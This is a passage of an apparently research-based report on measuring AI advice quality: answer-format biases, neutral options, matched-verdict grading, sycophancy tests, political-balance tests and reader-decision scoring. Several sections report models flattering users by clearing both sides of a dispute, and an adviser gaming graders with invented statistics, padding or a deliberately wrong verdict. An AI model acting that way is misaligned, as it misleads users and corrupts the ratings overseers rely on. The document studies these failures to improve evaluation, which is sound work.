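| Do you approve of signing? | yes / no | 30% | 30% |
| Do you oppose signing? | yes / no | 10% | 90% |
| Do you approve of signing? | no / yes | 50% | 50% |
| Do you oppose signing? | no / yes | 30% | 70% |

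Someone who used only the top form would conclude that the adviser is against the lease, and someone who used only the next one would conclude that it is strongly in favour. To get behind this, let $p_+$ be the share of answers that favour signing when "yes" means signing, and $p_-$ the share when "no" means signing. Huang calculates

$$\text{stance} = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad \text{pull} = p_+ - p_-.$$

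With "yes" printed first, the stance is $0.30 + 0.90 - 1 = 0.20$ and the pull is $0.30 - 0.90 = -0.60$. With "no" printed first, the stance is again 0.20 but the pull is only −0.20. Both numbers run from −1 to 1, so the adviser slightly favours signing, and the format influences its answers much more than its opinion does.

The pull can then be split in two. The pull towards the word "no" in either order is −0.40, the average of −0.60 and −0.20. The pull towards whichever option comes last is −0.20, half the difference. The two add up to −0.60 when "no" comes last and partly cancel to −0.20 when "no" comes first.

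This still leaves a tendency to affirm or reject whatever the question proposes, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmation. Huang therefore repeated the test with letters, with A standing for affirming in some versions and for rejecting in others. Varying the question, the meaning of the letters and the printed order gave eight versions. Some models still tended to approve when asked whether they approved, and to oppose when asked whether they opposed. The letters and the order couldn't explain this, because each letter and each position stood for affirming equally often. Huang calls the tendency verdict attachment.

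The full experiment used 20 well-known moral dilemmas, ten models in 23 configurations and 1.35 million questions. Every configuration had at least one pull that was clearly different from zero, but the kind varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, had the largest overall yes/no pull at −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the last option. It had almost no verdict attachment. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked nearly free of bias in the yes/no test (−0.08), but its verdict attachment in the test with letters was 0.42, the highest of all. A pull towards affirming and a pull away from the word "yes" can apparently cancel out, so a developer who balanced only the questions and the order would have ranked this model among the best.

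More reasoning reduced some of these pulls. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero and lowered Luna's verdict attachment from 0.42 to 0.22. But requesting reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will do any. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model did none in 96.5% of cases.

The pulls matter most in close decisions. Huang models the probability of choosing an option as

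$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance, measured separately with rating scales, $m$ is how far the format shifts it, and $s$ is how gradually the choice changes as the stance changes. Take $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$. An undecided adviser, with a stance of 0, chooses "Sign" 73% of the time in one format and 27% in the other. An adviser with a stance of 0.8 chooses it 99% and 95% of the time. The format has the same strength in both cases, but it shows only where the adviser has no strong view.

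A set of easy test questions can therefore make a format look harmless. Huang found this with Gemini 3 Flash, which showed a small overall pull mainly because few of the dilemmas were close calls for it. A developer who tests the format only on obviously good or bad leases will learn little about its effect on the ones in between, where owners are most likely to want advice.

### Writing freely, then sorting the answers

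To fix this, Huang still requires a decision but drops the list of answers. The model reads the dilemma and the two possible courses of action, then says in its own words what it would do. A separate model, the judge, records which course the first model chose, or that it made "no clear commitment". Huang tested this method on 21 of the configurations, using judges from two model families.

Both judges found a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, even though the models had no labels to choose from and could have avoided choosing. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored and never recorded opposite choices. The decisions matched the stances from the rating scales fairly closely, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

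That is much better agreement than van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when a model labelled free replies to Reddit quarrels, but Huang's task was easier because the answering model had to choose between only two courses of action. Comparing two model judges is also a weaker test than comparing a model with people, because both models may mislabel an answer in the same way.

The judges agreed 99.3% of the time, but all 159 disagreements were about whether an answer committed at all. By a rough calculation from Huang's figures, they can have agreed on at most about 250 noncommittal answers. They were therefore almost perfectly reliable about which course an answer chose, but much less reliable about whether it had chosen one. Huang recommends passing such answers to someone else instead of forcing them into a category.

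The developer could tell the adviser, "State what you would do about this lease", and have judges sort the replies into "sign", "don't sign", "depends on a stated condition", "declines to say" and "no verdict". The break-clause reply would then count as "depends on a stated condition" instead of "sign". The judges would probably disagree more than Huang's did, because the extra categories are close to the boundary that gave those judges trouble. People should therefore read a sample of the replies, especially those the judges disagree on.

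### Taking away the neutral answer

Fixed options distort results most when a model would otherwise answer that neither option is better. A disputed finding about GPT-4o shows how much a neutral option can matter. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another. They concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

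Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for every pair of 11 countries, in both orders and three times. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o again ranked the countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries got the same score.

Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking came largely from the design of the test. This seems right about the headline result, because someone who values lives equally but has to choose will produce some kind of ranking. But the neutral answer may also be incomplete, because the forced answers produced a consistent ranking and coin flips would not. Training may have taught the model that "no preference" is the proper answer about nationality, while a leaning remains that could matter when the model has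 to choose, such as when an aid agency has one plane and can't send it to both countries. The developer should report both results, and give more weight to the forced one if the system will have to make such choices.

GPT-4o doesn't always choose the neutral answer when one is available, though. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney, given their ages, drinking habits and number of dependants. The models, including GPT-4o, rarely chose the "Flip a coin" option. People chose it much more often than even the closest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

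The researchers then tried other wordings of the option not to choose a patient: that both deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The models still seldom chose it. When they had to choose a patient, their answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. Some of this difference is expected, because the comparison is between many people and one model asked repeatedly. But a hospital that consults one model nearly always gets the same answer, and can't learn from it how much people disagree. These models are all old now, so newer ones may behave differently.

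Advising the hospital to flip a coin differs from declining to answer, because it gives the hospital a way to decide. Some people would defend it as the fairest way to choose between two patients with equal claims. This report therefore treats "flip a coin" as a verdict and "I need more information" as an abstention. A rating that labels both "undecided" would lose that distinction.

Giving a model the option not to choose doesn't ensure that it uses the option appropriately, and training on examples may not fix this. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on the choices of 132 people, including their decisions to flip a coin. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a firm choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. People differ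 in what they find hard, so nobody could have predicted every flip. Still, a developer who looked only at the overall rate of indecision would have greatly overestimated how well the training worked.

### When declining is the better answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) argues for AI systems that serve people with differing values and describes three ways to do this. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular outlook on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a given population would.

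Matching a population's answers makes sense for simulating an opinion survey, but it is a strange way to give advice. If 70% of people would give the kidney to the younger patient, an adviser that matches them recommends that patient to about seven committees in ten and the older patient to the rest. Each committee sees one verdict and doesn't know it might have received the other. Presenting the range of views is more useful here, because the committee has to defend its choice to patients and families and needs to know which objections reasonable people will raise. Dickerson and colleagues similarly warn that a single firm recommendation can hide minority views and make a decision harder to contest.

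The objection is that advice has to help someone act. The committee must choose who gets its one kidney, and an essay on three theories of fairness won't help it choose. Romasanta and colleagues object to "do both" on similar grounds, because strategy involves giving something up. An adviser can also refuse to choose in order to avoid blame.

I think the strength of each argument depends mostly on why people disagree.

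When people disagree about facts, as they might about the breakfast trade, a good adviser can weigh the evidence and should usually give a verdict. When they agree on the facts but differ over values, as with the kidney, the adviser has no special authority to settle the matter. It can still respect the disagreement and give the committee something to act on by attaching a verdict to each view: "If you want the most years of life from this kidney, choose the younger patient. If you think both have an equal claim, draw lots." The committee can tell which condition applies, because it knows or can decide what it values.

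The effect of declining also depends on what the user will do without a verdict. Someone with asthma who gets a balanced discussion may well stay at home, so declining has nearly the same effect as bad advice. A café owner who hears "I can't recommend either way without seeing your accounts" can send the accounts the same afternoon. Just as the abstention threshold can be set by the stakes, a rating could penalize abstentions heavily when delay is dangerous and lightly when the user can easily find out more.

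OpenAI and Anthropic both leave room for declining, but in different ways. OpenAI's Model Spec, as reorganized in October 2026, centres on human intent. An owner who asks "Should I sign?" intends to get an answer, so the adviser needs a reason to withhold one. The Spec also aims to help users make their own decisions, which favours giving reasons along with the verdict. Anthropic's constitution puts more emphasis on honesty, and allows Claude to decline openly but not to evade. The January 2026 version reserves this reticence mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and calls for plain answers where the evidence is clear.

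Both documents seem to favour giving a verdict on the lease. On the kidney, Anthropic's wording points towards setting out the competing views, while OpenAI's seems to make the response depend more on what the committee asked for.

### Ties and "no opinion" options for graders

Developers face a similar choice about whether to let graders call two answers equally good. If they ban ties, every comparison produces a preference. Some of these preferences will be real ones that the grader would otherwise have been too lazy to work out, but others will come from the answers' layout or order.

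Suppose 100 graders compare "Sign", with reasons, to the café survey, and 36 prefer "Sign", 24 prefer the survey and 40 have no view. If the developer allows ties and drops them, "Sign" wins 60% of the remaining votes. If the developer bans ties and the 40 choose at random, "Sign" should still win, with about 56%. But if 30 of the 40 pick the survey because it is longer, the survey wins with 54%. Banning ties therefore does little harm when undecided graders choose at random, but it can change the winner when they share a bias.

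Survey researchers have argued for decades about the equivalent question of whether to offer a "no opinion" option. The traditional view is that it stops people from inventing opinions. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) tested this view with nine experiments in three household surveys. The option attracted people with less education, people who put little effort into the survey, and people who had already answered many questions. More people also chose it when they could answer in secret. Leaving it out did not make the answers worse, as measured by their consistency over time and their response to a change in the question. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may lose real opinions without improving the data.

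This is a fair argument for banning ties, or at least for not making them the easiest option, since a tired grader has good reason to call a tie. But people in an opinion survey report their own attitudes, which they know better than anyone else does, while most graders of advice know little about subjects such as commercial leases. Consistency is also a weaker test for graders, because one who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

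Villuri and colleagues found that forcing model judges to choose can make them pick whichever answer came first. Comparisons may also exaggerate small differences. Khan and colleagues had models judge pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, and found that comparing the letters directly produced more extreme preferences than rating each one separately. The number of points on the scale also changed the results.

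A developer can keep most of the benefit of forced choice by asking graders which answer they lean towards and how strongly. Graders can still choose "no difference", but they must give a short reason. This makes a tie at least as much work as a choice, so graders can't save effort by choosing it. Graders also need a "both bad" label for pairs in which neither answer gives the verdict the user asked for. Showing some pairs twice, with the answers in the opposite order, helps identify preferences that aren't real. If a grader picks the answer on the left both times, the developer should record a tie.

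## Comparing answers that reach the same verdict

A grader who picks "Sign" over "Don't sign" whichever answer comes first has a real preference, but it may be for the verdict rather than the advice. Someone who already thinks the café owner should take the site can reward "Sign" without weighing the reasons, and an adviser trained on such ratings will learn to repeat the grader's opinion. In a matched-verdict comparison, both answers give the same verdict, so the grader has to choose between them on some other basis.

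As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tried this design on advice. Researchers have used it for about ten years to rate arguments, and most of what follows about advice is inferred from their work.

### How agreement gets into a rating

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a standard test, in which people assume that the premises are true and say whether the conclusion follows. For example, the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. Replacing roses with cats makes the error obvious. Someone who accepts the argument about roses but rejects the one about cats is judging the conclusion instead of the logic.

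Everyday arguments have the same problem. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites several experiments in which people rated arguments higher when the claims matched their own beliefs and attitudes. Psychologists distinguish belief bias from myside bias. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* explains that myside bias comes from a person's own stance on the issue. A grader might mark down a good case for signing out of belief bias if they think second cafés usually fail, or out of myside bias if they campaign against chain cafés.

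There seems to be no equally direct test of model judges, but these judges have related weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists one called fallacy oversight, in which a judge checks only whether the final result is correct and ignores errors in the reasoning. Its example is "3.8 has fewer digits, so 3.8 > 3.11", which reaches a true conclusion by a bad rule. A judge's expectations can also override what it has checked. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two judges inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One had also received a false warning attributed to an expert, and it scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. Radharapu and colleagues found that models that stay neutral in their own answers often take sides when they compare two opposing ones.

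### Four answers about one lease

Here are four possible answers to the café owner, two for each verdict:

| | Strong reasons | Weak reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | "Sign. The street is busy at breakfast, the rent is close to what you pay now, and your manager can run the first shop." | "Sign. Successful owners expand, and the street has a good feel." |
| **Don't sign** | "Don't sign. Your winter takings won't cover a second rent, and the lease ties you in for five years." | "Don't sign. Running two cafés is a headache." |

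These four answers make six possible pairs. To see what each pair measures, suppose strong reasons add 1 to an answer's score in a grader's mind, and a verdict the grader agrees with adds 1.5. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the chance that the grader picks the answer listed first:

| Comparison | Grader who favours signing | Grader who favours declining |
|---|---|---|
| Strong "Sign" v. weak "Sign" | 73% | 73% |
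| Strong "Don't sign" v. weak "Don't sign" | 73% | 73% |
| Strong "Sign" v. strong "Don't sign" | 82% | 18% |
| Weak "Sign" v. weak "Don't sign" | 82% | 18% |
| Strong "Sign" v. weak "Don't sign" | 92% | 38% |
| Weak "Sign" v. strong "Don't sign" | 62% | 8% |

Both graders prefer the better reasons equally often when the verdicts match. If only the verdicts differ, their choices show only which verdict they agree with. In the last two rows the reasons and the verdicts both differ, and these pairs could do the most damage in training. A grader who favours signing picks the weak case for it over the strong case against it 62% of the time, so a developer who collected only that kind of pair from such graders would be rewarding poor reasoning.

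The arithmetic assumes that graders notice weak reasons equally well on both sides, but they may not. Someone who already wants the owner to sign may not look hard for faults in either argument for signing. If strong reasons add only 0.2 for that grader, the better argument wins 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Matching the verdicts stops agreement from deciding the winner, but a grader may still read both arguments carelessly.

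### Running the comparison

A developer could run the comparison like this:

1. Collect or write several answers for each verdict on the same lease, using the same facts about the café.
2. Label each answer's verdict and set aside any answer without one. "Sign only with a break clause" gets its own group, since a grader might favour it over a plain "Sign" for the clause alone.
3. Pair answers at random within each group, and vary which one comes first.
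4. Ask graders which answer gives better reasons for its verdict. Afterwards, ask what they would have told the owner.
5. Score the choice of verdict separately, for example by asking accountants who haven't seen any of the answers.

If graders who would sign and graders who would decline choose differently within the same pairs, agreement is still affecting the ratings.

In the nearest precedent, *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych made 16,927 pairs of arguments on 32 topics from two debate websites. They paired only arguments on the same side of a proposal, because they thought readers would struggle to set aside beliefs about subjects such as faith or sexuality. Five people judged each pair and explained their choice. When asked for their own views, 66% had none on the topic, 20% agreed with the arguments they were judging and 14% disagreed. Habernal and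 Gurevych took this as a sign that the ratings had no systematic bias, but without opposing pairs to compare, they couldn't measure how much bias their design had removed. The graders in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) also compared arguments on the same side of the same topic.

The last step of the procedure matters because a reward model learns only from the gaps between scores. Adding 5 points to every answer that says "Sign" leaves every gap within the matched pairs unchanged. A reward model trained on those pairs alone could therefore score all "Sign" answers above all "Don't sign" answers by accident, and an adviser trained against it would then recommend signing every lease.

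To prevent this, the developer can subtract from each answer's score the average for answers with the same verdict on the same lease, then add a score for the verdict. Suppose the right verdict adds 1, the wrong one adds 0, and the reasons can raise or lower the total by up to 0.3. A badly argued right answer then scores at least 0.7, and a well-argued wrong one at most 0.3. If the reasons could change the total by more than 0.5, a well-argued wrong answer could outscore a badly argued right one.

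Subtracting the average throws away some evidence, though. If nobody can write a decent case for signing, that is a reason to think the owner shouldn't sign.

### Natural pairs and pairs written to order

The easiest way to get matched pairs is to have the adviser answer each question several times and keep the answers that agree. This produces more pairs for easy questions, where the adviser hardly needs help, than for close ones. If the adviser says "Sign" 95% of the time for one lease, about 905 of every 1,000 random pairs will match. If it is evenly split on another, only about 500 will.

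Those 905 pairs also include very few for the minority verdict. Both answers say "Sign" in about 902 of them and "Don't sign" in only two or three. If signing is a mistake, the developer has almost no examples of how to argue for the right answer. The developer could keep sampling until both verdicts have enough answers, but when only 5% of answers say "Don't sign", it takes about 40 attempts to get two of them. Using several different advisers would help only if they disagree.

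Natural answers also differ in length as well as reasoning. In *Are You Convinced?*, Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues (2019) found that always picking the longer argument matched the human choice for 77% of Habernal and Gurevych's pairs, while their own trained model matched it for only 81%. Graders most often said they chose an argument for its extra detail or reasons, so length isn't entirely superficial. But an adviser trained on these ratings could learn to write more without reasoning any better. Gleize and colleagues built a new collection of pairs in which the longer text was at most 30% longer than the other. On those pairs, always picking the longer text did about as well as always picking the first.

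Writing pairs to order lets the developer control length and easily cover both verdicts. But a grader may react to how the answers were written. For example, if a person wrote the strong case and a model weakened it, the grader may be responding to the model's style. Rewriting both versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with vague answers, reduces this problem.

A model may also argue better for one side than for the other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), models argued both for and against their prior beliefs, and a model judge tended to rate the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This difference would mislead a developer who used the texts to decide which verdict had the stronger case, but it doesn't distort comparisons between answers that reach the same verdict.

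### One conflict, told from each side

Matched pairs can't show whether an adviser chose its verdict to please the person asking. A developer can test for this by having both parties to a dispute ask for advice. Suppose the café owner and the landlord disagree about who should pay for a broken boiler. If the adviser tells each of them that the other should pay, at least one has received bad advice, and the developer can see this without knowing who was right.

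*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,591 quarrels in which the Reddit forum had cleared the narrator. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and the models judged both versions, answering only "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for the worst model, a small version of Llama 3.

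This is strong evidence that many models' verdicts change when the other side asks, but the exact rate is less certain because rewriting a story from the opposite side is difficult. In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. A model that reads a version without the damning detail may be right to clear the narrator. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

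Models' verdicts also change when a story is retold without taking the other side. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold posts in neutral first-person or third-person language, 24.3% of verdicts changed, compared with only 7.5% after small edits such as removing a sentence. Their rewriting task was easier than Cheng and colleagues', and two reviewers found that all 100 altered posts they checked kept the central conflict. Some of the inconsistency in the two-sided test may therefore come from the change of voice rather than from sycophancy.

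The score also counts only one kind of inconsistency, which is clearing both sides. A model that blames every narrator scores 0%, even though it tells both the owner and the landlord that they are in the wrong. A model that never gives a verdict also scores 0%. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to be less flattering, and two of the trained versions scored 0%, but both gave neither label for most posts. A developer should report how often a model clears both sides, blames both sides and gives no verdict. More labels would also help, since "both of you share the blame" is a consistent answer that the two-label test can't record.

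In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on 1,000 of the same pairs with models available in spring 2026. They compared the programming interface that researchers normally use with the website or app that the public uses. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

| Model | Programming interface | Public website or app |
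|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The faulty rewrites may inflate all of these rates, but they can't easily explain the gaps, because each model saw the same stories both ways. Klem and Peters couldn't determine the cause. Hidden instructions that make the public versions warmer are one possibility, though DeepSeek's gap ran in the opposite direction. A developer who tests an adviser only through the programming interface may therefore misjudge the advice café owners receive.

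A simple program can score the two-sided test, which is a practical advantage over most ratings. Klem and Peters also used GPT-4o to judge whether replies were validating, indirect or too accepting of the user's framing. Its labels agreed only weakly with the labels that two people had both chosen (Cohen's kappa between 0.29 and 0.38).

Developers can avoid the rewriting problem by keeping the story fixed and changing only the opinion the user states. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models a short moral account and a first verdict, then had the user say that the action was wrong or that it was acceptable. For one 7-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, switching the user's opinion moved the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 84 percentage points on average. Huang and Cai followed 30 training paths from 10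 model families, and in most of them the deference appeared before assistant training, so biased graders can't be its only cause. For the lease, the developer could add "I'm fairly confident I should sign" to one copy of the question and "I'm fairly confident I shouldn't" to another, and the verdict should usually be the same.

### Paired prompts about politics

AI developers use a similar method to check whether their models treat political opponents equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for essays defending Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The two replies should be equally helpful even though their conclusions differ, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether they had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5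 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic's model graded its own answers along with its competitors', so the small gaps between the top scores mean little. The models also ran with different settings, and GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. OpenAI has its own test of political bias, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did better on it than OpenAI's earlier models.

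Anthropic compared its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with others. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was noncommittal, saying only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. Claude failed such pairs because that user hadn't received the help they asked for. If both replies had been equally empty, a test of balance alone would have detected little wrong, which is why Anthropic also measures refusals.

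Grading with several models may not remove political bias. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) points out that on contested topics a judge model's leanings can't be separated from its labels, and it uses the majority vote of three models from China, Europe and the United States. That is sensible, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a majority vote doesn't reliably improve on a single judge, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

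Equal treatment of both sides is also a poor goal for most practical advice. If the lease is plainly ruinous, the best honest case for signing should be shorter and weaker than the case against it. An adviser trained to make the two cases equal would have to pad the case for signing or leave out some of the case against it.

### How an adviser could win with bad advice

A grader who compares two answers that both say "Sign" can't penalize either for being wrong. The better-argued answer wins even if the site is sure to fail, and its arguments make the owner more likely to follow the bad advice.

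The design also has no rule for handling the café survey, which has no verdict and therefore no match. Leaving it unscored would let an adviser avoid low marks by never giving a verdict, so the developer still needs a separate deduction for missing verdicts.

An adviser could also learn to sound convincing. In one of Habernal and Gurevych's pairs about compulsory physical education, four of five graders preferred an argument that blamed a lack of physical activity for 112,000 deaths "in the year 2011 so far", and one of the four explained that it "uses statistics". Graders didn't have to check the number, and their instructions told them not to judge whether the proposition was true. That may be reasonable in a study of persuasion, but an adviser trained this way could win by inventing a count of breakfast customers. Graders who have the owner's documents can mark down any claim that the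 documents don't support.

Ordinary plausible explanations can mislead model judges. When *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation, such explanations shifted the judges' decisions about as much as deliberate attempts at persuasion. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, padding swayed the smallest judge about 55% of the time and the stronger ones about 13%. But even a strong judge may have no way to tell a good rationalization from the real grounds for a verdict. One partial check is to change a fact that the reasons depend on. If the adviser says "Sign" because of the breakfast trade, and still says "Sign" for new reasons after being told that the street is quiet at breakfast, the breakfast trade probably didn't decide the verdict.

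Comparing answers only with others that share their verdict also gives an adviser an incentive to choose the wrong verdict. Suppose signing a lease is clearly unwise. Most answers that say "Don't sign" will then be well argued, so another good one will look average. The few that say "Sign" will mostly be poor, so a polished one will stand out. If the adviser's reasons would score 0.4 above the average for "Sign" but only match the average for "Don't sign", it does better by recommending the lease. To remove this incentive, the score for the right verdict has to be more than 0.4, which requires someone to know which verdict is right.

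## Scoring advice by the decisions readers make

A developer who knows which verdict is right can show an AI's answer to a reader, ask the reader to decide, and score the answer by whether the reader decides correctly. The score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of the answer, so an elegant survey of both sides earns credit only if it helps the reader reach the right verdict.

### What a text earns

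Suppose a developer has the old files on nine café sites. Four went on to make £100,000 and five lost £80,000. Each test reader sees a file and decides whether to sign. Some also see a text from an adviser, while the control group does not. The figures here are invented.

| What readers see | Sign for good sites | Sign for bad sites | Average result per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| File only | 60% | 60% | £0 |
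| File and a survey of pros and cons | 60% | 60% | £0 |
| File and "Sign", whatever the site | 90% | 90% | £0 |
| File and advice that fits the site | 85% | 25% | £26,700 |

The survey earns no more than the control group because it changes no decisions. Telling everyone to sign changes many decisions and also earns no more, but only because the developer chose a mix of sites on which signing every lease breaks even. With five good sites and four bad ones, telling everyone to sign would earn £6,000 per site more than giving no advice.

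This design doesn't require a verdict. If the survey had shown which sites couldn't cover a second rent in winter, readers might have turned down more of the bad ones, and the survey would have earned credit for that. A rule that only penalizes missing verdicts would mark that survey down as much as one with no useful information.

### When the best text depends on the reader

In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) tried this with reports on the Taiwanese stock market. Over 30 days, three people and three models read reports and picked shares to buy or sell. Some reports were transcripts from professional news channels. GPT-4o wrote the others, covering either the most active shares or the ones the journalists had mentioned. The table shows how often each investor's trades were right after reading the reports published at the close of trading.

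| Investor | Journalists' report | GPT-4o, most active shares | GPT-4o, journalists' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 57% | 55% |
| Person A | 48% | 49% | 57% |
| Person B | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Person C | 42% | 75% | 54% |

All three models did best with the journalists' reports, but all three people did better with GPT-4o's reports on the same shares. A developer who tested the reports only on models would therefore have picked the ones with which these people did worst or nearly worst.

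With three people, this is a hint and no more. Person C's 75% is so far from everyone else's results that luck probably explains much of it. The investors also read several reports about the same day, so something they learned from one could have affected their trades on another. And nobody traded without a report, so the experiment can't show whether any of the texts helped at all. (Scores below 50% don't prove that they did harm, because a trade counted as right only if the price moved by more than about half a percent in the right direction.)

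The accuracy figures also cover only the trades that investors chose to make. Investors were told to choose shares they felt confident about and could do nothing if, for example, the information was too vague. A report so noncommittal that nobody traded on it would therefore drop out of the average. The models made about 17 trades on average after a journalist's morning report and about five after GPT-4o's report on the most active shares, so the percentages compare decisions about different shares. Asking every reader about the same list of shares would fix this, as would scoring in money, with zero for any share the reader doesn't trade.

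Huang and colleagues recommend model investors as standard evaluators because people vary and a model's decisions are easy to reproduce. Reproducibility is a real advantage, but their own table is a good reason not to rely on it, since a model can produce the same wrong ranking every time.

### What readers must know before their choice can be wrong

Before marking a reader's decision as wrong, the developer has to check that the reader could have got it right. According to Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, participants need to know which actions they can take, what might turn out to be true, and how each combination will be scored. They also need to be able to work out how likely each outcome is. Either the text gives the probabilities, or the experimenters explain how common each outcome is and how reliably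 the text predicts it.

In one example study, people decide whether to book flights that might be delayed. In one version, booking a punctual flight earns $0.50 and booking a delayed one loses $1. Declining a punctual flight loses $0.50, and declining a delayed one earns $0.80. If the chance of delay is 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average and declining earns 2 cents, so the right choice is to decline, even though the flight will probably be on time. In a simpler version, both kinds of error cost the same, and the right choice at 40% is to book. A participant who doesn't know which version applies can understand the forecast perfectly and still choose wrongly, and a developer who scores advice by readers' decisions would then blame the text for the error.

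Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with AI help. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to find the best choice in at least one condition. If researchers in the other studies assigned texts at random and one text led to more correct answers, they can conclude that it helped more, but not that the people who read the other text reasoned badly.

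A reader can also decide poorly for reasons that have little to do with the advice. Hullman and colleagues list four causes of poor decisions: a reader might start with a wrong idea of how often new cafés fail, miss something in the text, draw the wrong conclusion from what they noticed, or judge the odds correctly and still pick the wrong option. The adviser has most control over whether readers miss something. To separate these causes, the developer can ask readers for a probability as well as a choice. If a reader correctly puts the chance that demand holds at 30%, below the 44% needed to justify signing, and signs anyway, the text conveyed the odds even though the decision was poor.

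### Training on readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Ideally, they would have rewarded a model for the real decisions its users make, but that information is very hard to collect, so they rewarded it for the accuracy of readers' forecasts instead.

They describe the reader as a function $f$. Given a question $x$ and a text $z$, the reader produces a list of probabilities, $f(x,z)$, with one for each possible answer. If the true answer is $y$, the text earns

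$$R = \log f(x,z)_y,$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the truth. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, but it scores the reader's forecast instead of the adviser's.

In this example, a model writing about a patient correctly assigns a 60% probability to condition A, 30% to B, and 10% to C. The table shows the average score each of four texts would receive, assuming readers respond as listed.

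| Text | Reader's forecast for A, B and C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "60% A, 30% B, 10% C" | 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.90 |
| "Probably A" | 60%, 20%, 20% | −0.95 |
| "Several conditions could explain this" | 33% each | −1.10 |
| "It is A" | 98%, 1%, 1% | −1.85 |

The confident text scores worst because the answer is B or C 40% of the time, and the reader has then given the correct answer only a 1% probability. The vague text scores badly because the reader learns nothing from it. "Probably A" loses a little because the reader can't tell that B is more likely than C, which could matter to a doctor choosing the next test.

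Like the penalty rule for wrong answers, this reward can't distinguish an honest "I don't know" from an empty survey, but it gives the model a reason to say more whenever it knows something useful. Band and colleagues similarly point out that an abstention doesn't tell the user which answers are plausible or how likely each one is.

The training works like this:

1. Take a trivia question with a known answer, and have a language model turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
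2. Have the model that is being trained write many paragraphs in reply. A stronger model summarizes them in one paragraph and bases its stated confidence on how often each claim appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band, for example, the summary gives that band with about 90% confidence. Then train the first model to write like the summaries.
3. Have it write new paragraphs. A simulated reader lists the possible answers in each one and gives them probabilities, and the model earns the logarithm of the probability on the right answer.

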